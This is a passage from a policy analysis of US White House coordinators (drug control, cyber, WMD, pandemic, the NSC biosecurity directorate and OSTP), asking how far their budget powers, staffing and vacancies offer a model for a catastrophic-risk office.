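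The Department of Health and Human Services agreed to change its budget sooner. The drug office drafted a refusal letter in October 1997 because it thought the department's substance-abuse agency was asking for too little to expand drug treatment. After two meetings, the department sent OMB an amended budget with about $192 million more for drug programs. Officials at the agency told GAO that resubmitting a budget was unusual. OMB then cut the agency's drug budget below its first fall request.

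| Agency | Enacted, fiscal 1998 | First fall request | Level certified | President's request | Enacted, fiscal 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Enforcement Administration | 1,200 | 1,309 | 1,309 | 1,255 | 1,299 |
| Customs Service | 606 | 773 | 773 | 673 | 956 |
| Substance-abuse agency | 1,320 | 1,438 | 1,630 | 1,360 | 1,481 |
| Department of Defense | 848 | 809 | Refused | 883 | 937 |

*Drug control budgets in millions of dollars.*

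Certification did not increase the president's request for three of the four agencies. The president requested less for the agency that cooperated than it had first asked for, and more for the department that resisted than it had first asked for. The office appealed to OMB for $719 million more across five initiatives. The president approved $100 million, and the office could recommend how to divide it. Four agencies in one year are too few to prove much, but winning over an agency appears to be of limited use if OMB is unconvinced.

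Congress's final drug budget was $816 million above the president's request, and much of the extra money paid for work the office had recommended, such as border inspection. The director and the administration nevertheless opposed one of the laws behind the increase because they considered the law congressional micromanagement.

### How often the office has used its powers

No complete count of later refusals is readily available. A low number would be hard to interpret, because agencies might be complying in advance or the office might be avoiding fights. McCaffrey's staff sent agencies warning letters in the summer of 1997, and he used the letters as informal agendas for meetings with cabinet secretaries. If such a meeting changes a budget, the office has no reason to refuse that budget in the fall.

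The office has used its other powers even less. In 1999 its officials told GAO that they had never transferred money between agencies or issued a fund control notice, and could not recall rejecting a request to shift funds. They preferred negotiation and feared that taking an agency's money would damage their relations with it. But GAO thought the possibility of a fund control notice made the office more persuasive.

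Certification also takes a lot of work. The 1988 act called for separate reviews of programs, agencies and departments, which GAO found impractical in 1993, partly because the office had too few staff. In 2011, some agencies said the office's guidance reached them too late to affect their first drafts, according to GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy*. The office had 115 full-time posts in 2002, 98 in 2012 and 65 in 2022.

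Certification can also fail because the office has no strategy to judge budgets against. GAO's *Drug Control* (2019) found that the office issued no strategy for 2017 or 2018 and so could not complete certification. The strategies for the previous five years had all been late, and the one for 2016 came out in January 2017. Anyone copying this model for catastrophic risk should provide for a missing strategy, perhaps by keeping the last one in force until a new one replaces it.

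### The National Cyber Director

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel Congress set up to study the country's defenses against cyberattacks, recommended the cyber post in March 2020. It wanted a Senate-confirmed official in the White House to advise the president and coordinate the agencies' work. The Trump administration had abolished the NSC staff's cybersecurity coordinator position in 2018. In September 2020, GAO found it unclear which official was responsible for carrying out the national cyber strategy.

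Congress created the post in section 1752 of the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2021. SecurityWeek notes that this followed the discovery of the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders got into federal agencies through a software supplier. But the commission had recommended the post months before anyone discovered the hack.

The U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* makes the director the president's principal adviser on coordinating cybersecurity policy. The director leads coordination of the national strategy and of planning for major attacks, and reviews agencies' annual budget proposals. But the director only tells each agency head whether the proposal is consistent with the strategy. The agency does not have to change its proposal, and the director does not issue a certificate to Congress.

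The law also expressly preserves every agency head's existing authority, much as the 2022 Act denied the DHS Secretary new powers. The director may not direct military operations, criminal investigations, diplomacy or intelligence work. Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* concludes that the director's only independent authority is to hire staff. That seems legally correct, although agencies may still listen to a director whom the president visibly supports.

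The often-mentioned limit of 75 staff applies only to people whom the director hires outside the usual federal rules on employment and pay. The director can hire others under those rules, and agencies can lend staff for up to three years without charging the office.

Congress gave the national cyber director some duties that overlap with those of the NSC staff. The director offers the NSC advice "for their consideration" and must work with the national security adviser on plans for responding to major cyberattacks. The president must approve those plans. From 2021 the NSC staff also had its own deputy national security adviser for cyber, so two White House officials could claim to speak for the president on cyber policy.

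The boundary with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps protect civilian networks, is a little clearer. The director consults companies "in support of, and in coordination with" CISA's head. That wording gives CISA the lead, but a company could still hear from both offices about the same threat.

Sean Cairncross became National Cyber Director on August 2, 2025, more than six months after the previous director left, and still held the post in March 2026, according to *United States National Cyber Director*. The law still gives him only an advisory role in agencies' budgets.

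| Feature | Drug director | Cyber director |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President, with Senate confirmation | President, with Senate confirmation |
| Staff | 65 authorized posts in 2022 | No overall limit in the law; up to 75 hires outside the usual rules |
| Power over budget requests | Can require changes before OMB review, then certify or refuse | Can advise agency heads |
| Power over appropriated money | Can block some shifts of funds and direct the timing and purpose of spending | None |
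| Access to the president | Adviser with the rank of a department head, but not necessarily a cabinet member | Principal adviser on coordinating cybersecurity policy |
| Reports to Congress | Strategy, budget decisions and a statement of the office's own needs | Annual reports on threats and on the strategy's progress |

The drug director must also testify before congressional committees and send them a "good-faith" statement of the office's budget needs whenever the office asks the president or OMB for money. This lets Congress see if a president is underfunding the office. Formal rank is a weaker guarantee of influence. The drug director belonged to the cabinet from 1993 to 2009 but not afterward, according to *Office of National Drug Control Policy and Its Role* (Sacco and Finklea, 2021).

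### A hypothetical case: food without sunlight

Suppose a catastrophic-risk coordinator wants the Agriculture Department to prepare for a loss of sunlight caused by smoke from a nuclear war or particles from a huge volcanic eruption. The coordinator thinks research on hardy crops and plans for emergency food would cost $60 million a year, but the department intends to request $5 million. Both figures are invented. The department already takes part in drug budget certification, so its budget staff would know the procedure.

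With the drug director's powers, the coordinator would put the goal in a national strategy and recommend the work to the Agriculture Secretary by July 1. When the Secretary submitted the $5 million request, the coordinator would reply that an adequate request would be $60 million. The Secretary would have to ask OMB for that amount, but could attach a statement that the extra $55 million would take money from, say, food inspection.

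OMB might cut the request back to $5 million. The coordinator could appeal to OMB and the president, but would probably lose if neither thought the danger was urgent. Congress would still have the coordinator's written finding that the work needed $60 million, and a sympathetic appropriations committee could provide the money.

If Congress provided the $60 million, the department would need the coordinator's approval before asking to move $8 million of it to another program. A fund control notice could require the department to commit money for crop trials in the first half of the year. The coordinator could take money from another agency only if that agency's head agreed.

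A coordinator with the cyber director's powers would read the $5 million request and tell the Secretary that it did not fit the strategy. The Secretary could still send it to OMB unchanged. The coordinator could then complain to the president and mention the shortfall in an annual report to Congress, but could not hold up the request or direct how the department spent its money.

Even the stronger powers would be harder to use for food than for drugs. Research on cold-tolerant crops also helps farmers with ordinary frosts, so the department could relabel existing work as preparation for a catastrophe and claim it was already spending enough. The coordinator would need staff who could check that claim.

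The coordinator would also have to defend the $60 million. The drug office and the health department argued over how many people needed treatment but weren't getting it, even though they had data on drug use. Officials planning for a loss of sunlight would be arguing about an event that no modern government has faced on that scale. The drug office treats adequacy as a collective judgment by its staff rather than a technical calculation. A catastrophic-risk coordinator who did the same could be accused of making up the number.

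### Whether these offices change anything

Some critics of White House "czars" say that they exercise power without Senate approval, while others say that they are blamed for problems they lack the authority to fix. Senate confirmation addresses the first complaint for both the drug and cyber coordinators. The second complaint applies strongly to the cyber director, and the drug office's history also gives it some support.

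John Carnevale, who had managed the drug office's budget and strategy work, made a version of the second complaint to a House subcommittee. Carnevale (2008), in *ONDCP’s Progress in the War on Drugs*, calculated that funding to reduce drug supply had grown by almost 57 percent between fiscal year 2002 and the request for 2009. Over the same period, funding to reduce demand had grown by 2.7 percent, and spending on prevention had fallen by a quarter. He argued that the budget was moving in the wrong direction because the research favored treatment and prevention.

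Carnevale also accused the office of leaving a lot of spending out of the drug budget and letting its coordinating groups lapse, and said it was "no longer seen as a serious player". By then Carnevale ran a consulting firm that advised governments on drug policy, and may have had an interest in a different approach. The testimony points to a limit of certification. The director tests budgets against a strategy written for the president, so certification can make agencies follow a poor strategy just as well as a good one.

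The balance of spending later changed. About 67 percent of the fiscal year 1999 drug budget went to reducing supply, but Sacco and Finklea describe the shares for reducing supply and demand as roughly similar in more recent years. They connect the change with a broader shift toward treating drug use as a public health problem. The office may have helped, but Congress, the health agencies and the public were also changing their views.

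In 2021, more than 100,000 Americans died of drug overdoses, the first time the annual total had passed that level. No one can know how many would have died without a drug office, and a coordinator has limited influence over which drugs reach the market. Still, after more than 30 years of certified budgets, it would be hard to argue that certification had solved the problem. A catastrophic-risk office would find it even harder to prove its worth, because a year without a catastrophe would look the same whether or not the office had done anything.

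The cyber office has a shorter record. SecurityWeek credits it with leading the work on the National Cybersecurity Strategy. This is some evidence that an office without budget power can get agencies to agree on a document, but it doesn't show whether they changed their spending afterward.

The drug office has at least lasted. Its legal authorization lapsed in 1997 and 2003, according to GAO and the Congressional Research Service's *War on Drugs* (2009), but Congress kept funding the office until new laws renewed the authorization. Its grants may explain some of that support. In 2022 it oversaw $403 million for regional drug enforcement and community prevention groups, and the enforcement program operated in all 50 states, so many members of Congress had a local reason to protect the office.

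Carnevale wanted to move the prevention grants elsewhere because they distracted the office from policy. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed moving both programs to other departments for a similar reason. The office's total budget would have fallen from about $457 million to $21.8 million (ONDCP 2025). The office requested $21.8 million again for fiscal year 2027, with 72 full-time posts (ONDCP 2026). A smaller office might coordinate better, but fewer people outside Washington would have a reason to defend it.

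## Coordinators that presidents left without a holder or staff

A White House coordinator's legal powers matter only while somebody holds the post. Congress has created two other coordinators for subjects close to catastrophic risk, one for weapons of mass destruction (WMD) and one for pandemics. George W. Bush never filled the WMD post, and Barack Obama gave the work to a member of his own staff. The pandemic office opened under Joe Biden and lost all its staff within six months of Donald Trump's return to office. As of 2026, Congress had not repealed either law.

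### The coordinator for weapons of mass destruction

The WMD post came from a law that Bush signed on August 3, 2007, to carry out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. The U.S. Code's *Preventing Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism* (2020) lists three of those recommendations on WMD, none of which was to create a coordinator. Congress added the coordinator, along with a separate office in the Executive Office of the President.

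The coordinator was to be the president's principal adviser on stopping chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from spreading or reaching terrorists. The coordinator would write a strategy with measurable targets, lead the agencies' joint work and check their progress. The coordinator would also oversee a combined budget and ensure that it "adequately reflects the priority of the challenges". But the law did not specify how the coordinator could make an agency change its budget request, so the coordinator's power over budgets was much vaguer than the drug director's.

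The George W. Bush administration had opposed the post from the start. Its *Statement of Administration Policy* (2007), issued in January while the bill was before the House, called the post "unnecessary" because the executive branch already had extensive ways to coordinate this work. Officials also objected that a privacy board elsewhere in the bill would interfere with the president's management of the executive branch, but did not make that argument about the coordinator. Bush's *Statement on Signing the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act* (2007) welcomed the removal of several other provisions but did not mention the post. The post was still empty during the 2008 campaign, when the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation urged the next president to fill it.

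Gary Samore, a former NSC official whom Obama chose within a week of taking office, did not legally hold the position Congress had created. The Ploughshares Fund's *President Names WMD Czar* reported that Obama had chosen him for it, but a list by the Arms Control Association (2009) gives his title as White House Coordinator for Arms Control and WMD Terrorism. He joined the NSC staff without the Senate confirmation that the 2007 law requires, and the law also bars the coordinator from holding any other federal position.

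Samore did much of the work that the law assigned to the post. The Counter Extremism Project's *Gary Samore* describes his role in nearly the statute's words, as principal adviser to the president on all matters relating to arms control and the prevention of WMD proliferation and terrorism. He coordinated the agencies' programs for four years and represented the president in preparing two international summits on nuclear security. His record is the best evidence that a president can get the work done without the statutory post.

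However, Congress lost some access. The law had preserved its access to the coordinator's documents and staff and required a yearly report on the strategy with the president's budget, but neither obligation applied to an official on the NSC staff. Collina reports in *White House Fills Expanded WMD Post* that Samore's successor in 2013, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, took a new NSC position that added defense policy to the portfolio. White House officials expected this to improve coordination, and it may have, but Congress had wanted someone to work full time on preventing WMD.

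The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, created by the same 2007 law with former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent as chairman and vice chairman, anticipated this problem. Its report, *World at Risk*, suggested that a senior adviser could work within the NSC, in the vice president's office or at the head of a separate White House office, but the commission worried about requiring Senate confirmation. Confirmed officials normally testify before Congress and NSC staff do not, so the next president would probably have to keep a confirmed coordinator off the NSC staff. The coordinator and the NSC staff might then give agencies conflicting guidance, and the president would have a reason to rely on someone other than the coordinator.

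In December 2008 the commissioners warned that, without urgent action, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated this forecast to Obama, but he still relied on his NSC staff.

The post still appears in an official print of the U.S. Code dated April 2026, under the title *Office of the United States Coordinator*. A separate provision has the president designate a National Coordinator for Nonproliferation Matters, who works under the direction of the NSC and does not need Senate approval. Samore's job was closer to this looser design.

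### The pandemic office

Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, a standing White House office, through the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which became law on December 29, 2022. The 2022 Act, which had become law six days earlier, required only assessments for other catastrophic risks.

The U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* makes the director the president's principal adviser on pandemic policy and a member of both the National Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council. The director leads an interagency working group that includes OMB, oversees drills, and is supposed to make sure agencies apply lessons from past outbreaks. Under the U.S. Code's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise*, the director also co-chairs the body that coordinates the government's work on vaccines, drugs and other medical defenses.

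Under the statute, the director's main function is to advise. The director also gives department heads "strategic direction", but an agency faces no penalty for ignoring it. Agencies are only "authorized" to give the director information, whereas Kennedy's 1962 order let the head of the emergency planning office require it.

| Feature | WMD coordinator, 2007 | Pandemic director, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
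| Appointment | President, with Senate confirmation | President alone |
| Deadline for appointment | None | None |
| During a vacancy | A deputy, also Senate-confirmed, takes over | No rule |
| Other federal jobs | Forbidden | No rule |
| Employees | No maximum or minimum | At most 25; no minimum |
| Role in budgets | Oversee a combined budget | Consult OMB and work on problems through the president's budget |
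| Reports | Strategy report to Congress every year | Report to Congress every two years; public outlook at least every five |

The office opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired major general. In April 2024, Biden issued an executive order that transferred the White House COVID-19 coordinator's duties to the new director and abolished the coordinator's position. This was a sensible way to avoid duplication, but the older post would no longer be there if the new office closed.

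A former leader of the office, writing in Think Global Health, credits it with leading the domestic response to bird flu, Marburg virus and a strain of mpox. Its staff also mapped investment in medical defenses across the federal government, which the writer believes helped move research toward emerging threats such as bird flu. The writer was defending their own work, and the agencies might have done some of it anyway. Goodman, in *Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office*, describes the office's more routine work of holding regular meetings where agencies shared their plans for bird flu. The office also wrote a playbook for responding to outbreaks.

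NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* puts the office's peak size at 15 employees in 2024, while its former leader remembers more than 20 experts. Staff on loan from other agencies may explain the difference.

### A year with no staff

The second Trump administration inherited six of the office's staff, all of whom had left by the end of June 2025. Accounts differ on whether the office had a director in those months. NOTUS reports that the administration had appointed Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, to lead it, and a tracker kept by the health policy organization KFF listed him as director that May. The office's former leader says that Parker never received that appointment and instead ran the NSC staff's biosecurity directorate. This account is more plausible because the former leader knew the office from the inside. Everyone agrees that Parker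 resigned that summer. After that, neither the office nor the directorate had anyone in it.

In June 2026, the tracker still showed the director's post as vacant, according to KFF. The following month, as an Ebola outbreak grew in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the White House borrowed Sara Brenner from the Department of Health and Human Services to lead the office. Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, returned to the NSC staff. Former officials told NOTUS that both were capable, but one of the officials objected that nobody could run the office "as an army of one".

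On November 30, 2026, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named Brenner acting commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026) reported. The pandemic law does not stop the pandemic office's director from holding a second job, so she could in principle keep both. In early December it was unclear who would run the office from day to day.

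The White House says that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council handle pandemic preparedness together. One overdue task suggests that this arrangement has been slow. In 2025 Trump paused research that could make pathogens more dangerous and gave OSTP deadlines of up to 180 days to issue new guidelines. OSTP had not issued them by July 2026. A former official blamed turnover among the NSC and OSTP staff working on the subject. The pandemic office had helped finish similar policies under Biden, so keeping it open might have helped, although OSTP was responsible for the new guidelines.

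Its effect on outbreaks is harder to judge. Public health experts criticized the administration's response to several outbreaks as slow or inadequate. But the administration was also cutting staff at the health agencies and delaying public health grants, according to the watchdog group American Oversight (2026). Those cuts and delays could have slowed the response even if the White House office had been fully staffed.

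### What Congress can do about a vacancy

A hearing is the simplest response, but it works less well when the office has no director to question. The NSC staff who do the work instead do not normally testify. A committee can call the budget director or a cabinet secretary, but either can truthfully answer that the coordinator's job belongs to somebody else. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *World at Risk* records a hearing on the Graham–Talent report in December 2008, weeks before Bush left office and too late to change his mind.

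Responsibility within Congress is also divided among many committees. According to the Arms Control Association, the Graham–Talent commission counted 16 House committees and 14 Senate committees overseeing DHS. An office for all catastrophic risks would cover at least as many subjects as DHS, and if its leadership were vacant, each committee could assume that another was monitoring the vacancy.

Congress can withhold funding for something the president wants until the post is filled. Withholding the neglected office's own budget would achieve nothing. The president can veto such a bill, and few members would risk a government shutdown over a post most voters have never heard of. PEER's *Congress Should Withhold Support for Agency Requests Until Trump Nominates Qualified Leaders* describes a broader version of this tactic, which several groups proposed during the COVID-19 pandemic. They wanted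 lawmakers to consider refusing key administration requests until the president nominated qualified people for vacant posts across the government.

Both statutes require reports from the coordinator, so if a president leaves the post empty, there is no one to write them and tell Congress that the office has been neglected. The pandemic director's second report to Congress, for example, was due on June 29, 2026, when the office had no staff.

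Senators can also place a hold on a nominee, which signals an objection to a quick vote and forces the majority leader to spend scarce floor time or negotiate. In July 2026 the Senate health committee approved nominees to lead the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the health department's preparedness office, according to CIDRAP's *Nominees to lead CDC, pandemic preparedness office move forward*. The committee is also supposed to receive the White House pandemic office's reports, so its members could use such nominations to ask that the White House office be staffed.

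But senators can block a nominee more easily than they can get the one they want. The White House dropped Heidi Overton's nomination to lead the FDA after Republican senators reportedly objected to her views. Soon afterward, the administration made Brenner, the only person it had sent to run the pandemic office, the FDA's acting head.

Members of Congress have mostly tried gentler methods, such as letters. In June 2020, two years after the Trump administration dissolved the NSC's global health directorate, six Democratic senators wrote to Trump asking for a separate White House pandemic unit (Associated Press, 2020). In February 2025, lawmakers asked Trump to restore interagency communications and to encourage every state to join a program testing milk for bird flu (Beach, 2025). The pandemic office had held regular bird flu meetings until that January. A president can ignore a letter without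 penalty, and its main use may be to build support for a later law.

Outside pressure has continued. In July 2026, American Oversight filed requests for the government's pandemic plans and records of meetings the office had convened. In October, Senator Patty Murray's *Senator Murray Launches Public Health for America Working Group* (2026) announced an effort to prepare bills for a public health system better protected from political interference. According to CIDRAP's *White House pulls Heidi Overton’s nomination for FDA chief*, Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, which will let them choose hearing topics and decide which nominations move forward.

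### The case for leaving presidents alone

Many people would say that Congress should not fight over these posts. Presidents have to trust the people who advise them privately, and each president works differently. Congress can create an adviser's job but can't make the president read the adviser's memos. If it forces an appointment, the president can choose someone unimportant and make the real decisions elsewhere, while agencies waste time working out which official to believe.

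The WMD case supports this view fairly well. Obama had a trusted official doing the job, and Senate confirmation might have made that official less useful to him. Nixon's choice of a budget official to lead the recovery from Hurricane Agnes also supports this view.

The argument is weaker for the pandemic office. It assumes that the president will replace an unwanted office with something better suited to the way he works, but for much of the year after Parker left, neither the office nor the NSC directorate had a senior person working on pandemics. Three councils may formally share the responsibility, but their members all have other jobs. A former official told NOTUS that agencies sometimes need someone to "break the tie and say who's in charge". An adviser who rarely sees the president could still do much of the office's other work, such as meetings and the playbook, provided that agencies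 kept attending.

A reasonable compromise would let the president choose the official and whom the official reports to, but require a named person to hold the job full time. Congress could then complain about an empty post without defending a particular organizational structure.

### Making an empty post more costly

Senate confirmation is the most commonly suggested protection, but these cases offer little support for it. The WMD post, which required confirmation, never worked as Congress designed it, while the pandemic post, which did not, at least opened and ran for about a year and a half. The drug and cyber directors are both confirmed and have done better, but their offices also have more to offer a president. Confirmation gives Congress a right to question the holder, which is useful only when the post is filled.

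Rules for vacancies have not helped much either. Under the 2007 law, a deputy took over if the coordinator's post was empty, but the deputy also needed Senate confirmation, so a president could leave both jobs unfilled. A career official would be a better choice because they would already be working in the office when the president left, though they might still lack influence.

Time limits on acting officials are another possibility. Federal law generally limits acting service in Senate-confirmed positions to 210 days. The CDC passed that limit in March 2026 without a nominee, according to HealthDay's *The White House Delays CDC Pick* (2026), but Jay Bhattacharya continued to perform the director's duties. He told KFF Health News that he expected to stay, perhaps "acting in the capacity of the director, whatever the heck that means". The White House named a nominee within a few months, so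 the deadline may have had some effect, but the agency still ran without a confirmed head. The limit also would not apply to the pandemic director, who doesn't need Senate confirmation.

Congress capped the pandemic director's staff at 25 but set no minimum, so an office with no employees complies with that rule. Requiring a minimum staff would close that gap. Neither case shows whether a minimum would work, and a president could fill the positions with staff on short-term loan. But Congress could count them, which is easier than proving that an office has lost influence.

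Giving the coordinator duties that other officials depend on might work better. If no agency could move money between programs without the coordinator's signature, a vacancy would annoy cabinet secretaries, who would complain to the president. The drug director has a weak form of this power, but agencies can manage without a director because unanswered requests are approved automatically. Removing that rule would make a vacancy more disruptive, but a quarrel over an appointment could then hold up useful spending. The pandemic director co-chairs the medical-defense body, but this gives even less leverage because the other co-chair can keep the meetings going.

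Grants have the best evidence, although it comes from one case. They may have helped the drug office survive, and the pandemic office had no comparable program. A catastrophic-risk office could run a modest grant program, perhaps to help states plan for long power outages and food shortages, so that people outside Washington would notice if the office closed.

Someone other than the coordinator needs to do the reporting, because the coordinator's post may be vacant. Congress could require OMB's director to publicly report any vacancy longer than 90 days and explain who is doing each of the coordinator's duties. GAO could check the report. Nobody has tested this with either office, and a president determined to ignore the post might ignore the report too, but the duty would fall on an official who needs Congress's cooperation on the budget every year.

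## The NSC staff and the science office as homes

A president who doesn't want a new coordinator could give the job to people who already work in the White House. The NSC staff has directorates for regions such as the Middle East and subjects such as counterterrorism, and it could add one for catastrophic risk. OSTP, the science office, could coordinate the work through a group of agency officials. Neither step requires a new law, and each body has some relevant experience. The NSC staff has had a directorate for epidemics, and OSTP has coordinated federal work on asteroids and solar storms.

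### How a directorate reaches the president

New presidents usually set out how the NSC will work in an early memorandum (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Trump's current memorandum, *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (White House, 2025), keeps the four levels of meetings that every administration has used since 1989.

If a biosecurity directorate wanted the government to buy more protective masks, a member of the NSC staff would chair a policy coordination committee, where assistant secretaries from the departments would compare the options. The Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, would check the analysis and settle what it could. The Principals Committee, made up of cabinet members, could approve the purchase only if no voting member present objected. Otherwise, the question would go to the full council, which the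 president chairs.

A directorate can therefore get a decision without any legal power over agencies or budgets. The deputy director of OMB also has a standing invitation to deputies' meetings, so the budget office can learn of a proposal before it reaches the cabinet.

The directorate would have difficulty getting onto the agenda. Members can propose items, but each committee's chair decides which to include, and the risk of a supervolcano would have to compete with any current war or hostage crisis. The national security adviser chairs the Principals Committee for most subjects and the homeland security adviser chairs it for domestic ones. A global catastrophe would fall under both, so the directorate might need to persuade two advisers.

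### The global health security directorate

The Obama administration created the Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense after Ebola spread through West Africa. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *NSC Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense Dissolved* dates its creation to 2014, while other accounts put it a year or two later. The directorate monitored outbreaks and coordinated the federal response to them.

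Around May 2018, John Bolton, then national security adviser, merged the NSC's Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense with two other functions into a Directorate of Counterproliferation and Biodefense. Some staff moved to a unit for international organizations. The senior director, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left the NSC.

Few people outside Washington cared about the merger until COVID-19 arrived. Bolton then said that global health had remained a top priority and that the NSC's experts had been critical in handling an Ebola outbreak in 2018 and 2019, according to The Hill's *Bolton defends decision to shutter NSC pandemic office* (2020). Tim Morrison, who had run the merged directorate, said that no staff member had lost a position, according to The Daily Signal's *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office*. Just Security's *Lessons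 Ignored* replied that the Ebola outbreak had posed no real threat inside the United States, and that putting pandemic experts in a weapons directorate did not prepare the country for a pandemic at home.

Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist, told Congress it would be nice if the office still existed, but he would not necessarily call closing it a mistake (Riechmann, *Trump disbanded NSC pandemic unit that experts had praised*).

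Bolton's defenders seem right that much of the expertise survived. But the merger left one senior director responsible for both pandemics and weapons proliferation while North Korea and Iran were taking up much of the president's attention. Nobody can show that a separate directorate would have changed the response to COVID-19, since a president can also ignore a senior director who works only on pandemics.

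Biden restored the directorate in 2021, according to Briefly's *How Trump Threw Out the Pandemic Playbook*. By the end of his term, as many as 30 people in the White House worked on biological security, former officials said in ChinaTechNews' *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). At least half of them probably worked in the separate pandemic office.

The directorate continued into Trump's second term with a small team from the Biden administration, but it was empty after Gerald Parker resigned in July 2025. By then, the pandemic office had given its outbreak playbook to the NSC. A year later, a former official told NOTUS that the staff had probably taken the playbook out again, but did not know how closely they were following it.

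By August 2026, the White House was rebuilding its biosecurity work, partly because officials feared that AI could make deadly pathogens easier to create. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) still urged Trump to restore White House capacity. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* listed the post of US Coordinator for Global Health Security as vacant.

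In about a decade, presidents created this directorate, merged it, restored it, let it empty and began to restaff it. None of these changes required a vote in Congress.

### The staff cuts of 2025

The biosecurity directorate emptied during much wider cuts. Most NSC policy experts are "detailees", on loan to the White House from the State Department, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and elsewhere. On January 22, 2025, the White House told 160 of them to clear their desks, according to *The Purge* (Curlee, 2026). Julia Curlee was the acting head of the NSC's intelligence directorate until the administration removed her in April 2025.

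In May 2025, the White House planned to cut the 350-person NSC staff by about half and move many of its powers to the State and Defense departments. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2025) that the NSC was "the ultimate Deep State". According to the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ, some directorates were to merge or close, and most of the others had only a few people left.

Estimates of the NSC staff's size after the cuts differ. A source in Central Florida Public Media's *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup* (2025) expected it to be about as large as at the end of Trump's first term. Curlee puts the staff at the end of that term at roughly 119 policy experts and counts fewer than 50 by June 2025. The White House started hiring again later that year, according to Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak's *Trump Administration Restaffs National Security Council After Cutting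 Its Size* (2025).

Curlee also reports that regular meetings of assistant secretaries never resumed. Without them, a directorate loses the first step in getting an issue to the president. The homeland security adviser's office grew over the same period and ran far more smoothly, so a catastrophic-risk team might have done better there.

Curlee has an obvious grievance, but one of the article's points applies to any administration. Detailees usually stay for one to two years, and Curlee estimates that they need 12 to 18 months to learn the job, so many leave soon after becoming good at it. Such short stays are a poor fit for a subject on which a single plan may take ten years to carry out.

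Critics of a large NSC staff also have a case. The staff peaked at 222 policy experts under Obama, and two of his former defense secretaries, Robert Gates and Leon Panetta, accused it of micromanaging the departments. Congress later capped the professional staff at 200. A directorate for catastrophic risk would count toward that cap, so when the NSC is close to it, the new directorate would have to take posts from others with more urgent work.

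### The resilience strategy and the risk register

On March 18, 2025, Trump gave the NSC staff tasks similar to those a catastrophic-risk office would have. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) made the national security adviser responsible for five of the six products it called for.

| Product | Responsible official | Main partner | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Resilience Strategy | National security adviser | President's economic policy adviser | June 2025 |
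| Review of critical infrastructure policies | National security adviser | OSTP director | September 2025 |
| Review of policies for keeping the government running | National security adviser | Relevant agencies | September 2025 |
| Review of preparedness and response policies | National security adviser | Relevant agencies | November 2025 |
| National Risk Register | National security adviser | OMB director | November 2025 |
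| Simpler categories for emergency planning | Secretary of Homeland Security | NSC committees | March 2026 |

Six weeks after the order, Trump removed his national security adviser, Mike Waltz. Marco Rubio took over the job while remaining Secretary of State. The strategy was due just as the NSC reached its smallest size, which may help explain why Trump did not issue the strategy until June 23, 2026. The White House's *Presidential Message on National Preparedness Month* (2026) gives that date.

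The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) is a short statement of principles. It sets out what citizens, companies, states and the federal government should each do, but has no budget or timetable and assigns no tasks to particular agencies. It does not mention pandemics, nuclear war or asteroids, and AI appears only as a technology to build and use.

The strategy's approach to risk would also be awkward for a catastrophic-risk office. According to the strategy, all-hazards planning, which covers every kind of threat under one system, "has reached the limit of its utility". Officials should instead measure risk through realistic assessments, not "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". The 2022 Act, by contrast, requires a list of threats, however unlikely they are. An official could reasonably call a pandemic worse than COVID-19 realistic, but would find it harder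 to say the same of a supervolcanic eruption. The strategy does reserve federal effort for events that no state can manage alone, and a global catastrophe would clearly qualify.

The register could be more useful. The order requires it to identify and quantify "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure and the people who use it, and to inform federal budget priorities. OMB's involvement matters because the 2022 Act gave OMB no role. But accidents are neither natural nor malign, so someone reading the order literally could leave out a laboratory leak or an AI system that does harm by mistake. The register might also omit risks that nobody can quantify. RAND's 2024 assessment, for example, gave no likelihood for an AI catastrophe.

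In June 2026, seven months after the deadline, the strategy still described the register as forthcoming. No published version of the register is easy to find as of late 2026. The order required the adviser to publish the strategy but only to coordinate the register's "development", so an unpublished draft may exist.

Trump's strategy was the second with that title in 18 months. Biden's version, the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2025), came out in his last days in office. It paid more attention to disasters that trigger others or strike at the same time, which is closer to how a global catastrophe might unfold. Trump ordered a new strategy about two months after its release.

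### OSTP's law and its working groups

OSTP has a firmer legal basis than any NSC directorate. Congress created it in May 1976 through the National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act. The director, whom the Senate must confirm, advises the president on the scientific side of national problems, including security and health. The director also helps OMB review agencies' research budgets and helps the president coordinate federal research, but the law does not let the director give agencies orders.

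The 1976 law also required OSTP to look five years ahead for national problems that science might help solve. Carter moved this task to the National Science Foundation the next year to keep the White House staff small.

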